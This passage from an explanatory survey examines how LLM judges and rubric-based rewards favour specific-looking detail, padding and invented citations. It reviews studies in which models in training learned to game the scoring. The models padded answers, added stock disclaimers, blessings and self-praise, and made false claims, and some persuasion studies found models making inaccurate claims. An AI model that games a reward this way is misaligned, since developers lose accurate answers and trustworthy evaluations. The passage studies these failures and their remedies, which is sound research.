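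Fourteen pairs of answers test for concreteness bias. Each judge model was given every pair in both orders, for a total of 28 judgments, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o chose the correct answer 92.9% of the time, Llama-3-70B 89.3%, GPT-3.5 60.7%, Llama-3-8B 53.6%, and PandaLM, a model fine-tuned to compare answers, 14.3%. A slightly later model of the same size as Llama-3-8B supplied the relevance reward in Meta's factuality training.

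These scores are from 2024, and one judgment changes a score by 3.6 percentage points. The benchmark also has no matching pairs with the concrete details removed, so a judge may have missed some of the errors for reasons unrelated to those details. Missed errors alone can't easily explain PandaLM's result, though. A judge that only failed to notice errors would score about 50%, so something about the wrong answers must have led PandaLM to prefer them.

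As a remedy, Park and colleagues created 8,504 training pairs in which the worse answer looks better. In about a third of them, the rejected answer is GPT-4's response to a similar but different question, and the correct answer comes from a weaker model or an existing dataset. The rejected answer is therefore polished and concrete but off topic, like irrelevant padding. The other rejected answers contain planted faults, such as a wrong fact or an irrelevant passage.

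Most of the improvement came from ordinary training data. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on 268,000 existing preference examples raised its concreteness score from 53.6% to 92.9%, and adding the new pairs raised it to 100%. But with the new pairs, the score of one reward model (a model trained to rate answers numerically) fell from 100% to 92.9%, a difference of two judgments.

The researchers warn that a collection of counterexamples introduces the opposite bias, so they recommend using it only to supplement other data. If the original bias is toward concreteness, the opposite bias would be a preference for less detailed answers, which could bring back the vague answers that specificity measures are meant to discourage.

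### Newer judges and invented citations

False precision can still mislead more recent judges. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 500 pairs of answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. A language model had added invented citations, institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers but not the correct ones. In a second test, also built from TruthfulQA, the wrong answers sounded certain and the correct ones were hedged.

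The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the correct answer. The middle columns show results for the same citation test with two attempted remedies. In one, the prompt warns the judge about the bias, and in the other, the judge reviews its first verdict and decides again.

| Judge | Invented citations | With a warning | With a self-review | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
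| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 99.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 92.8 |

The main results don't include a score for the same pairs without the citations, so they don't isolate the citations' effect. The test with confident wording offers a rough comparison, since its questions came from the same source. Gemma did little better than chance when the wrong answers cited made-up studies, but it was right 92.8% of the time when they only sounded confident, so hard questions are unlikely to explain most of its errors on the citation test.

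The self-reviews suggest that a judge can spot an invented detail and still stand by its choice of the answer containing it. Claude chose the wrong answer in 106 of the 500 pairs, and reviewing its verdicts corrected only 28 of these errors. When the review failed, Claude typically recognized that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. The warning corrected 62 of the 106 errors.

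A warning could also make judges distrust real citations, and this test would barely detect it. Only the wrong answers contained invented authorities, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would get a perfect score. The percentages imply that the warning also turned about three of Claude's correct verdicts into wrong ones.

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tests seven models on individual claims instead of pairs of answers and measures how often their responses are factually wrong. Its benchmark, AuthorityBench, has 220,564 prompts that combine true and false claims with real and invented citations, and the same claims also appear without citations.

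Invented citations raised the error rate most when the claims were true, by between 3 percentage points (DeepSeek V3.2) and 22 points (Llama 3.1 8B). When the claims were false, invented citations reduced errors by 6.5 to 13.9 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, but raised them by up to 4.6 points for two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini.

Three of the models accepted fewer true claims and rejected more false ones, as one would expect if the citations had made them suspicious. Khurana and colleagues instead describe the errors on true claims as a failure of reasoning under the pressure of authority. Deference better explains the Gemma and Phi results on false claims. The prestige of the supposed journal made almost no difference in any model.

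Claude's self-reviews show that a model can reject a cited falsehood and still prefer the answer that contains it, so AuthorityBench can't establish how much a judge would reward an answer for its citations. The benchmark suggests that a fact checker might wrongly reject a true subclaim because it came with a made-up source. Its LLM grader couldn't verify whether sources existed, so the researchers gave it the correct labels, which a judge scoring new answers wouldn't have.

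Neither study compares two equally correct answers, one plain and one with invented details. That comparison would measure b in the calculation above much more directly.

### Judges that prefer vague answers

A bias toward concrete detail should at least protect against vague answers. Yet Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found that reward models often prefer them. The researchers made their test pairs in three steps:

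1. GPT-4o answers a question.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the answer to touch on more aspects of the topic without giving enough detail about any of them.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the vague version to be more concrete, going deeper into the aspect most relevant to the question while keeping roughly the same length.

The test compares the versions from the second and third steps. It leaves out the original answer because rewriting can change other features of a text, and comparing two rewritten versions reduces the effect of those changes.

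The 100 questions were about research on language technology, and people wrote 78 of them. Four reward models chose the vague answer about 61% of the time. Human labelers chose it much less often, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tested as LLM judges, also chose vague answers more often than the labelers did.

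Three of the researchers labeled the answers because the questions required expertise. They knew what the study was about and could probably recognize the vague answers, which may have widened the gap between people and models.

This result appears to conflict with concreteness bias, but the vague answers here cover many topics, unlike "I don't know" or "several factors may have contributed". GPT-4o was instructed to produce an overview that "sounds comprehensive". In the pump example, such an answer might include a general sentence each on inlet conditions, lubrication, seal integrity, electrical supply, operator training and maintenance history. A judge could mistake the number of statements for thoroughness.

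*OffsetBias* tests whether specific details can make a judge overlook an error, while *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tests whether a judge can prefer broad coverage to depth. A judge that rewards answers for looking well researched could fail both tests.

Formatting may explain some of the preference for vague answers. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues reproduce, the vague answer covers a series of labelled topics, while the concrete one is ordinary prose. In a separate test, models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time. The reward models' training data also included the *OffsetBias* pairs, in which many polished, detailed answers by GPT-4 are labelled as rejected. Park and colleagues' warning suggests that those pairs might have pushed the models toward vagueness, but nobody has tested this.

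### Retraining against vagueness

To correct the bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing training pairs in which neither answer was vague and had GPT-4o make the losing answer vague. They fine-tuned the reward models on 1,000 of these new pairs. The models then chose the vague answer 29.8 percentage points less often, and their disagreement with the human labelers fell by 22.7 points.

The published tests don't show whether this remedy creates a preference for padding. The vague answer loses in every new pair, so a reward model could fit the data by rewarding any concrete detail, including an invented pressure reading. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed, but the researchers call the benchmark a coarse measure.

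They do report possible overcorrection for two other biases. After retraining against list formatting, disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and after retraining against flattery, it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

In another experiment, the team trained against vagueness, excess length and jargon together. The models chose vague answers less often, down from about 61% to 38.5%, and also became less likely to choose longer or jargon-heavy answers. This version might resist long or technical padding, but it would offer less protection against "0.38 bar", which is neither. Running the 14 concreteness pairs from *OffsetBias* before and after retraining would be a quick first check, although a reliable result would need a larger set.

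### How quickly training finds a judge's bias

A bias in a judge matters more once a model trains against its scores. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how long a model takes to find one. In ordinary training, it is hard to tell when reward hacking begins, because a judge has many biases and nobody knows the true quality of each answer. The researchers' test environment, CHERRL, avoids this problem by adding a known bias to the reward:

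$$J_{\mathrm{biased}} = J_{\mathrm{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b_{\mathrm{target}}.$$

The first term on the right is an LLM judge's score for how well the answer meets a set of written criteria. A second judge sets b_target to 1 if the answer has the chosen feature and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments, α was 0.5. The model trains on the biased score, while the researchers track both. The "unbiased" score includes no bonus for the chosen feature, though its judge may have biases of its own.

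The team trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with bonuses for particular words, blessings, self-praise or a fixed format. They ran each bonus on one dataset of general instructions and one of health questions. They defined hacking as starting once the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the rewarded feature had both passed set thresholds.

It appeared in six of the eight runs. The odds ratio in the table covers the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun. It is the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A value above 1 means the feature was more common among successful answers.

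| Task | Rewarded feature | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Phrases of blessing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| General instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| General instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| General instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

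The features the model exploited early were about equally common in good and bad answers, while self-praise, which it exploited last, was much rarer in good ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with whatever else makes an answer succeed. The pattern is plausible but needs more testing, because there were only six runs and the features differed in several ways. The overall relationship held when the team changed α to 0.3 or 1.0 in representative runs.

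Once hacking began, the feature usually spread quickly. The fixed format spread more slowly, probably because it was harder to produce. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the fixed format 66% of the time and each of the other features at least 95% of the time.

The damage could be substantial. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training without an added bias raised its score to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

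CHERRL's experiments didn't include a bias toward concreteness, so applying these findings to one is an inference. Good answers often contain figures and names, which would make a bias toward them easy for a model to find. For example, if 60% of successful answers and 40% of unsuccessful ones contained an exact figure, the odds ratio would be 2.25, higher than any in the table. Figures are also easy to produce if nobody checks them. Both points suggest that a model would exploit the bias early and quickly, but a real judge's preference for detail is probably less consistent than a fixed bonus.

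### Human judges

People can also give too much weight to detail. The psychologist Brad Bell's short article *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* describes an early example, a study he published with Elizabeth Loftus in 1989. College students read a summary of a criminal case in which two eyewitnesses contradicted each other. Depending on the version, the defense witness said that the culprit had dropped "a few store items" or "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi".

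The detail had a large effect only when the prosecution witness admitted that she couldn't remember the items. In that case, 47% of students voted to convict after reading the general description, but only 6% did after reading the detailed one. When nobody asked her about the items, the detail had no statistically significant effect.

Bell attributes the result to the students' inference that the witness who remembered the snacks also had a better memory for the culprit's face. He notes that this inference may be wrong, since a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe found that people who identified a culprit correctly were worse at remembering peripheral details. Four later studies, however, found no significant effect of minor details on judgments of honesty.

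The courtroom result suggests that when one model admits it has no pressure reading and another invents one, a reader may take the admission as a sign of a worse diagnosis. This is an analogy, since the experiment used mock jurors and involved no AI.

In a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with language models instructed to persuade them. The most effective of eight persuasion strategies was to provide facts and evidence, which shifted opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive.

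Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. This is a correlation, and the strategies also differed in other ways. Many of the claims may have been relevant and useful, so their number doesn't measure padding.

Accuracy often fell as the number of claims rose. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the information-based strategy, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other strategies, it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate. The average conversation using the information-based strategy therefore contained nine or more inaccurate claims, compared with about two under the other strategies.

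Selecting replies for persuasiveness had a similar but smaller effect. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With open Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and added about one claim per conversation, while the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points.

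The study found no sign that falsehoods were especially persuasive. Telling a Llama model to use fabricated information didn't significantly change its effect on opinions, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Models may have been inaccurate simply because they made so many claims. Even then, false precision would become common if developers trained models on readers' reactions without checking the facts.

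In a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI beat elite debaters by 4.1 points, even after the debaters had practiced against it. In an earlier round, the AI's replies had averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. This supports the idea that the quantity of information matters, but the limits also changed the length and timing of the messages, so the experiment doesn't isolate the number of facts.

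The coaching led debaters to make 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. This is little evidence against the importance of factual claims, because the increase was only 1.6 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the expected gain would be about half a point, too small for this experiment to detect reliably.

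## Checklists that reward adding content

An LLM judge has less room to favor whatever looks detailed when it uses a checklist than when it picks the better of two answers. Developers write or generate a list of specific items for each prompt, called a rubric, and the judge only marks whether the answer meets each item. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists interpretability among the main advantages of rubrics, since a developer can see which items an answer passed, while a single overall score doesn't show why the answer received it.

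In training, the reward is the weighted share of the items that the answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Scale AI, write it as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|},$$

where w_k is the weight of item k and g_k is 1 if the judge finds that the item holds for the answer. Items with negative weights describe faults, so an answer earns their weight by avoiding them.

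Suppose a checklist for the failed pump has ten equally weighted items. Nine check whether the answer includes the cause, the inlet pressure, the state of the bearings, the state of the seal, the state of the motor, a reason for the pressure drop, a repair, a test to confirm the diagnosis, and advice to call a technician. The tenth checks that the answer contains nothing false. The short, informative answer gives the cause, mentions the low pressure, rules out the bearings, seal and motor, and contains nothing false, so it meets six items and scores 0.6. A longer answer that adds a made-up reason for the pressure drop, a stock repair, a stock test and the advice fails the tenth item but meets the other nine, so it scores 0.9.

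The first nine items are presence-based criteria, which an answer satisfies by including the required content, whatever else it includes. The tenth is absence-based and requires the answer to be free of errors or other unwanted content.

### Better with the checklist, worse without it

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 12,519 medical prompts with checklists from the RubricHub collection. In the run described here, the training judge was GPT-OSS-120B. On about 92% of items, it agreed with a panel of three stronger judges: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

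The panel then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the checklists, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. Both methods produced a majority winner on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the panel preferred the trained model when using the checklists and the original when judging without them.

Lenient marking by the training judge can't explain this split, because the same three judges gave both verdicts. The table shows their average ratings without the checklist, on a scale from 1 to 7.

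| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The prompt for the judges without the checklist probably made them rate long answers lower. It told them to rate conciseness, defined partly as an absence of padding, and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The team compared the panel's item-by-item marks with those of medical and science experts, but not its overall preferences, so human readers might not have preferred the original model as often.

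Correctness scores could have fallen without a higher error rate, because the scale was based on the number of errors. A 7 meant no detectable errors, a 5 meant one or two, and a 3 meant three or four. The answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778, so they could have lost points just by making more claims.

Mahmoud and colleagues extracted the claims from answers to 200 prompts at eight stages of training. They compared answers only within the same prompt, because hard prompts have both lower checklist scores and more errors, so pooling all prompts hides the relationship. As a prompt's presence-based score rose, the number of claims (correlation 0.44) and the number of false claims (0.20) both tended to rise. The score's correlation with the error rate was −0.01. Factual precision, the share of claims that are correct, might therefore not have revealed the increase in false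 claims.

### What the checklists paid for

To see what the checklists rewarded, the team had a language model classify 12,956 items from 500 prompts as presence-based or absence-based. Presence-based items made up 90.2% of the weight and absence-based items 8.6%, with the rest uncategorized. The table gives the percentage of each kind that the answers satisfied before and after training.

| What the item checks | Type | Share of weight | Before | After |
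|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | Presence | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| A list of things, such as three symptoms | Presence | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| Any mention of a topic | Presence | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| A safety disclaimer | Presence | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Style | Presence | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| Freedom from incorrect statements | Absence | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
| Avoidance of particular unwanted content | Absence | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |

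Overall, presence-based satisfaction rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while absence-based satisfaction fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Disclaimers gained the most, and specific statements, which usually require knowing something about the question, gained much less. Advice to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer, so a model can learn one sentence and add it everywhere, much as the models in CHERRL learned to add blessings.

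Giving absence-based criteria more weight is an obvious remedy, but only a very large increase would have lowered the score. At the existing weights, the rise in presence-based satisfaction added about 13.4 percentage points to the score, and the decline in absence-based satisfaction subtracted less than 0.2. With equal weights, the same change in behavior would still have produced a net gain of about 6.5 points. The score would have fallen only if the absence-based share had exceeded 14.9/(14.9 + 2.0), or 88%. This is not a forecast, because a model trained with different weights would behave differently. But the calculation suggests that the existing absence-based criteria covered little of what the judges disliked when they had no checklist. For example, the item "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria" does not discourage a digression that is true.

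Some checklists require padding. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) reproduces a RubricHub checklist for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a displaced ligament at the elbow. One of the checklist's 16 items requires two synonyms for the condition to appear at least twice each. Others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors. Two items favor a brief, focused answer. The response "Usually between 1 and 4, most often at 2 or 3" answers the question but would fail most of the items.

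Mahmoud and colleagues stress that their evidence about the cause is correlational. Presence-based satisfaction, length and false claims rose together, but the team didn't train a second model on rebalanced checklists to see whether the damage would shrink. They also ran each configuration only once.

A further test, on HealthBench, doesn't show the effect of a better-balanced checklist. The trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points there, and absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench's physician-written checklists. But this was the same model, trained on the same RubricHub checklists, and the judges who gave those ratings didn't see HealthBench's items. The smaller drop must come from the questions or from how the model answers them.

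### Errors in marking the checklist

A judge can also credit an item that the answer doesn't meet. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at items that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier. They calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected.

With the weaker GPT-4o-mini as training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in the medical run and from 63% to 75% in a science run. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The weaker judge's errors also harmed the answers more. Their overall ratings in medicine fell by 2.26 points, compared with 0.95 with the stronger judge.

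In 36.0% of the wrongly credited cases, the answer met only part of a compound item. In 34.6%, the judge inferred something the answer hadn't stated, and in the remaining 29.4% it accepted a related idea or a broad match of topic. With a lenient judge, padding can earn credit even for an item written to require an explanation. For example, if an item requires the answer to explain that low inlet pressure caused the cavitation, the judge might credit an answer that only lists the inlet pressure among other readings.

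These errors and the gaps in the checklist need different remedies. A stronger judge should reject the list of readings, but even a perfectly accurate judge would not lower the score of a digression that violates no item.

### Partial credit and free guesses

A weighted average also gives an answer points for intermediate steps even when its conclusion is wrong. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that such a reward encouraged models to accumulate partial credit and write overlong responses to science questions. Their checklists averaged 14.5 items, of which 4.3 were essential.

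They added a separate term for the final answer:

$$R = \frac{w_{\mathrm{ans}}\, j_{\mathrm{ans}} + \sum_i w_i\, j_i}{w_{\mathrm{ans}} + \sum_i w_i}.$$

Here j_ans is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer, and j_i is 1 if the response meets item i. Suppose the checklist items have a total weight of 10. A response with the wrong final answer meets items worth 8, and one with the right final answer meets items worth 2. Without the extra term, the wrong response scores 0.8 and the right one scores 0.2. If w_ans is 30, the wrong response scores 0.2 and the right one scores 0.8.

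If w_ans is only 5, the wrong response still scores higher, by 8/15 to 7/15. w_ans must exceed the combined weight of the other items to guarantee that partial credit can't make up for a wrong conclusion. Chen, Lin and colleagues describe the w_ans they use as dominant.

The change helped. On GPQA-general, a set of difficult science questions without answer options, the model scored 16.3 before this stage of training, 18.7 after training with the weighted average, and 23.6 with the final-answer term. Training on a single right-or-wrong verdict from a language model lowered the score to 9.8, so breaking the judgment into items had some value even with partial-credit gaming.

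The final-answer term still leaves a reward for extra content, because a response with the right conclusion scores higher for each additional checklist item it meets. The method also needs a reference answer.

The same incentive appears in a smaller task that has no checklist. In *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model is given a video of a person and names the person's emotions in its own words. The score groups related words, so that "joyful" can match "happy", and ignores redundant synonyms. A model could therefore add another word for the same emotion without lowering its score, and each additional emotion gave it another chance to match the reference list. The trained model produced long lists of redundant emotion words.

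Lian and colleagues tried three length penalties. One multiplies the score by

$$P = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{|y|}{|o|}\right),$$

where |o| is the number of emotion words in the model's answer and |y| is the number in the reference list. If the reference has three words, an answer with three keeps its full score, one with six keeps half and one with twelve keeps a quarter. Suppose that going from three words to six would raise the unpenalized score from 0.6 to 0.8. With the penalty, it falls to 0.4, so the extra guesses no longer pay.

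All three penalties stopped the overlong answers, and the task score fell only slightly, from 68.39 without a penalty to 67.79 with this one. The strictest penalty, which divided the score by one plus the number of surplus words, made the reward deteriorate during training.

A reference list of emotions gives some idea of how long an answer should be. The right length for an explanation is harder to set, because readers differ in how much context they need. A length penalty also limits only the amount of text. If it allows three sentences about the pump, a model that can't identify the cause could still fill them with part numbers.

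### Penalties for unwanted content

Some developers add checklist items that penalize padding or other known faults. RIFL, a training method that Yang, Guo and colleagues describe, adds a fixed set of such items to each checklist. Neither they nor Mahmoud and colleagues compare training with and without these penalties, so their studies don't show how well the penalties work.

A penalty has to be larger than the points gained from padding. In the pump checklist, the longer answer gained four items and lost one, so the item about false statements would need a weight of more than 4 to reverse the ranking.

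The right penalties are also hard to write in advance. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a checklist can list the facts an answer should contain, but can't easily list every way an answer might be misleading, bloated or off topic. A general item such as "contains nothing unnecessary" covers more cases, but it requires the kind of broad verdict that the checklist was supposed to replace, and the judge's preference for detail can influence that verdict.

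### Dropping items at random

At each training step, *Rubric Dropout* removes a random share f of the checklist items, keeping at least three, and leaves the rest as written. It scores all 16 responses to a prompt on the same reduced list, so their scores remain comparable. A phrase or layout that satisfies one item then earns a reward only on the steps that use that item.

Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub prompts, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, grade the models' answers to questions from other benchmarks. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. The late averages cover steps 400 to 600.

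| Training | Medical, peak | Medical, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On the science questions, the model trained on all items had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, and the one trained with half the items had fallen 16.4. Dropping about 60% of the medical items gave a late average of 27.7, slightly worse than no dropout. The benefit was also less consistent in the smaller models. At 1.7 billion parameters, dropping half the items made no difference to the medical average.

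Similar items can weaken the effect, because one may remain when another is removed. If two items reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. The team therefore grouped items with similar wording and removed each group as a whole. This raised the late average by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across the two subjects and three model sizes. Nearly all of these comparisons use one training run per setting.

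Without dropout, late answers were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late science answer ran to the length limit. The models trained with dropout produced more varied text, which is a good sign, but the study didn't measure relevance or conciseness. The stronger judge also marked checklists, so its scores are better evidence of fewer marking errors than of less padding.

There is also a reason to expect dropout to work poorly against padding that covers many items. Suppose one response meets n equally weighted items that the other responses miss. If each item has an independent chance f of removal, the response's average lead is (1 − f)n and the standard deviation of that lead is √(f(1 − f)n). The ratio of the two is

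$$\sqrt{\frac{n(1-f)}{f}}.$$

When dropout removes each checklist item half the time, the ratio of the mean reward to its standard deviation is 1 for a trick that satisfies one item and 3 for a long answer that satisfies nine. Dropout therefore makes the trick's reward noisy but leaves the long answer's fairly dependable. Yang, Guo and colleagues derive the general variance formula and treat it as an intuition, not a proven mechanism. If only one item checks that something is absent, dropout will also remove that item on about half of the training steps.

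### Attacking the checklist before training

Another defense looks for gaps in the checklist before a model can exploit them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, do this with a loop of attacks and repairs:

1. A language model writes a response that should satisfy every item but has a serious defect.
2. The usual judge marks it. If it gets full marks, a separate judge checks whether the defect is real and substantially lowers the quality.
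3. Another model revises the checklist so that it detects the defect.
4. The revision stands if the response now fails at least one item and a reviewing model approves the changes.

The loop runs for up to seven rounds. In one example, a checklist for a question about France's capital gives full marks to a response that names Paris but places it in Asia. The repaired checklist also checks the location.

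On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired checklists gave the better answer the higher score 77.09% of the time, compared with 70.11% for checklists written directly from the prompt and 73.97% for the best competing method. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing a defective response, accuracy dropped to 71.69%. The repaired checklists were hardly any longer than the originals, averaging 4.66 items against 4.36 on one benchmark, so the improvement didn't come from adding more requirements.

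The team then trained three models against the checklists, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. Its two losses were on win rates not adjusted for length or style. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test of responses, the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 27.70% to 39.64%. Adjusted for length, it rose only from 28.93% to 33.64%, so length may account for a good part of the unadjusted gain. RubricArmor still led every competing method after the adjustment. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this "indirect evidence" that it reduces reward hacking.

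Padding could be one of the defects the attacker tries. An attack on the pump checklist might give the right cause but surround it with part numbers, and a repair might add an item against irrelevant identifiers. But the separate judge must first agree that the part numbers substantially lower the quality. If it mistakes them for thoroughness, the attack fails and the checklist stays unchanged. The researchers acknowledge that this judge's errors can carry over into the revised checklist. The loop also ends before training begins, so a model could later find a kind of padding the attacker never tried.

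### Separating essential facts from context

GAMUT, a benchmark of factual completeness, sorts its checks by importance. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes its 1,813 questions, which have an average of 15.2 yes-or-no checks each. About 5.9 of these are critical to the answer, 5.8 are valuable and 3.5 provide context. Web evidence accompanies 94% of the checks.

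The tiers are useful only if the score treats them differently. If every check counted equally, an answer that missed all the critical ones could still score about 61% by passing the rest. Giving the critical checks more weight, or reporting each tier separately, would make that failure visible. The web evidence can establish that a fact is true, but not that the reader needs it.

A fixed list of checks, like the reference facts in *MAD-Fact*, gives no credit for a part number that isn't on it. But a model that doesn't know which facts are on the list can still improve its chances of scoring well by stating more facts, as the emotion model did, unless the score penalizes facts that match nothing on the list.

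## Can any specificity measure resist padding?

Each defense so far stops some padding and lets other padding through. Either developers haven't found the right measure yet, or there isn't one. The argument that there isn't one goes as follows:

1. A measure that reads only the text can reward only features of the text.
2. Two texts can get the same score while telling the reader different amounts about the question.
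3. Training favors whichever high-scoring text is cheaper for the model to produce.
4. Padding is usually cheaper, so it replaces information.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is true by definition. It applies to word rarity, counts of names and numbers, and sentence classifiers, but not to a judge that also reads the question.

An example proves premise 2. Suppose one engineer asks why the pump failed and another asks which bearing to order. "Cavitation stopped the pump" answers only the first question, and "The drive-end bearing is part 5520-K" answers only the second. A text-only measure gives each sentence the same score whoever is asking, so it ranks the two sentences the same way for both engineers, and that ranking is wrong for at least one of them. Better training data can't fix this. A developer who only asks about failures could reward answers that name a cause, but a model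 could then earn the reward by naming a cause at random.

Premise 3 is weaker, because equal scores don't by themselves favor the cheaper text. What matters is how often the model already writes each one. In a simplified version of reinforcement learning, each possible answer has a logit, a number that determines its probability, and an update changes the logit in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \bar r\bigr),$$

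where π(y) is the answer's probability, r(y) is its score and r̄ is the average score. Say the model gives a vague answer 60% of the time, a padded one 30% and an informative one 10%, with scores of 0, 1 and 1. The average is 0.4, so the padded answer's logit rises by 0.18 and the informative answer's by only 0.06. The padded answer pulls ahead although the scores are equal.

That advantage would disappear if the model named the cause as often as it listed part numbers. A model that can identify the cause needs only four words to state it, so the premise holds best for questions the model can't answer.

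The conclusion is also too strong, because a model can name the cause and then add dates as padding. Padding replaces information only when an answer can't fit both, for instance under a length limit, or when a consistency check makes naming the cause risky.

### A theorem about imperfect rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied a more general problem: when can optimizing an imperfect reward make behavior worse? They compare policies, which are rules giving the probability of each action. For a language model, a policy amounts to the probability of each possible answer. If J₁ is a policy's average true reward and J₂ its average reward under the imperfect substitute, or proxy, the pair is hackable when there are two policies π and π′ such that

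$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

One of their examples is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that gives points only for the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true score. A proxy that gives points only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on it than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more.

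Their main theorem concerns sets of policies that contain an open set, which roughly means that every probability can shift slightly in any direction. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same value or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. Restricting the set to policies with close to the best proxy score doesn't avoid this result, because the smaller set also contains an open set.

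For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful, imperfect, unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies can't all lie on one line, as they would if each were a mixture of the same two behaviors.

The pump shows why mixtures matter. Suppose a measure gives these scores:

| Answer | Information about the question | Score |
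|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0 bits | 0 |
| Padded | 0 bits | 1 |
| Informative | 2 bits | 2 |

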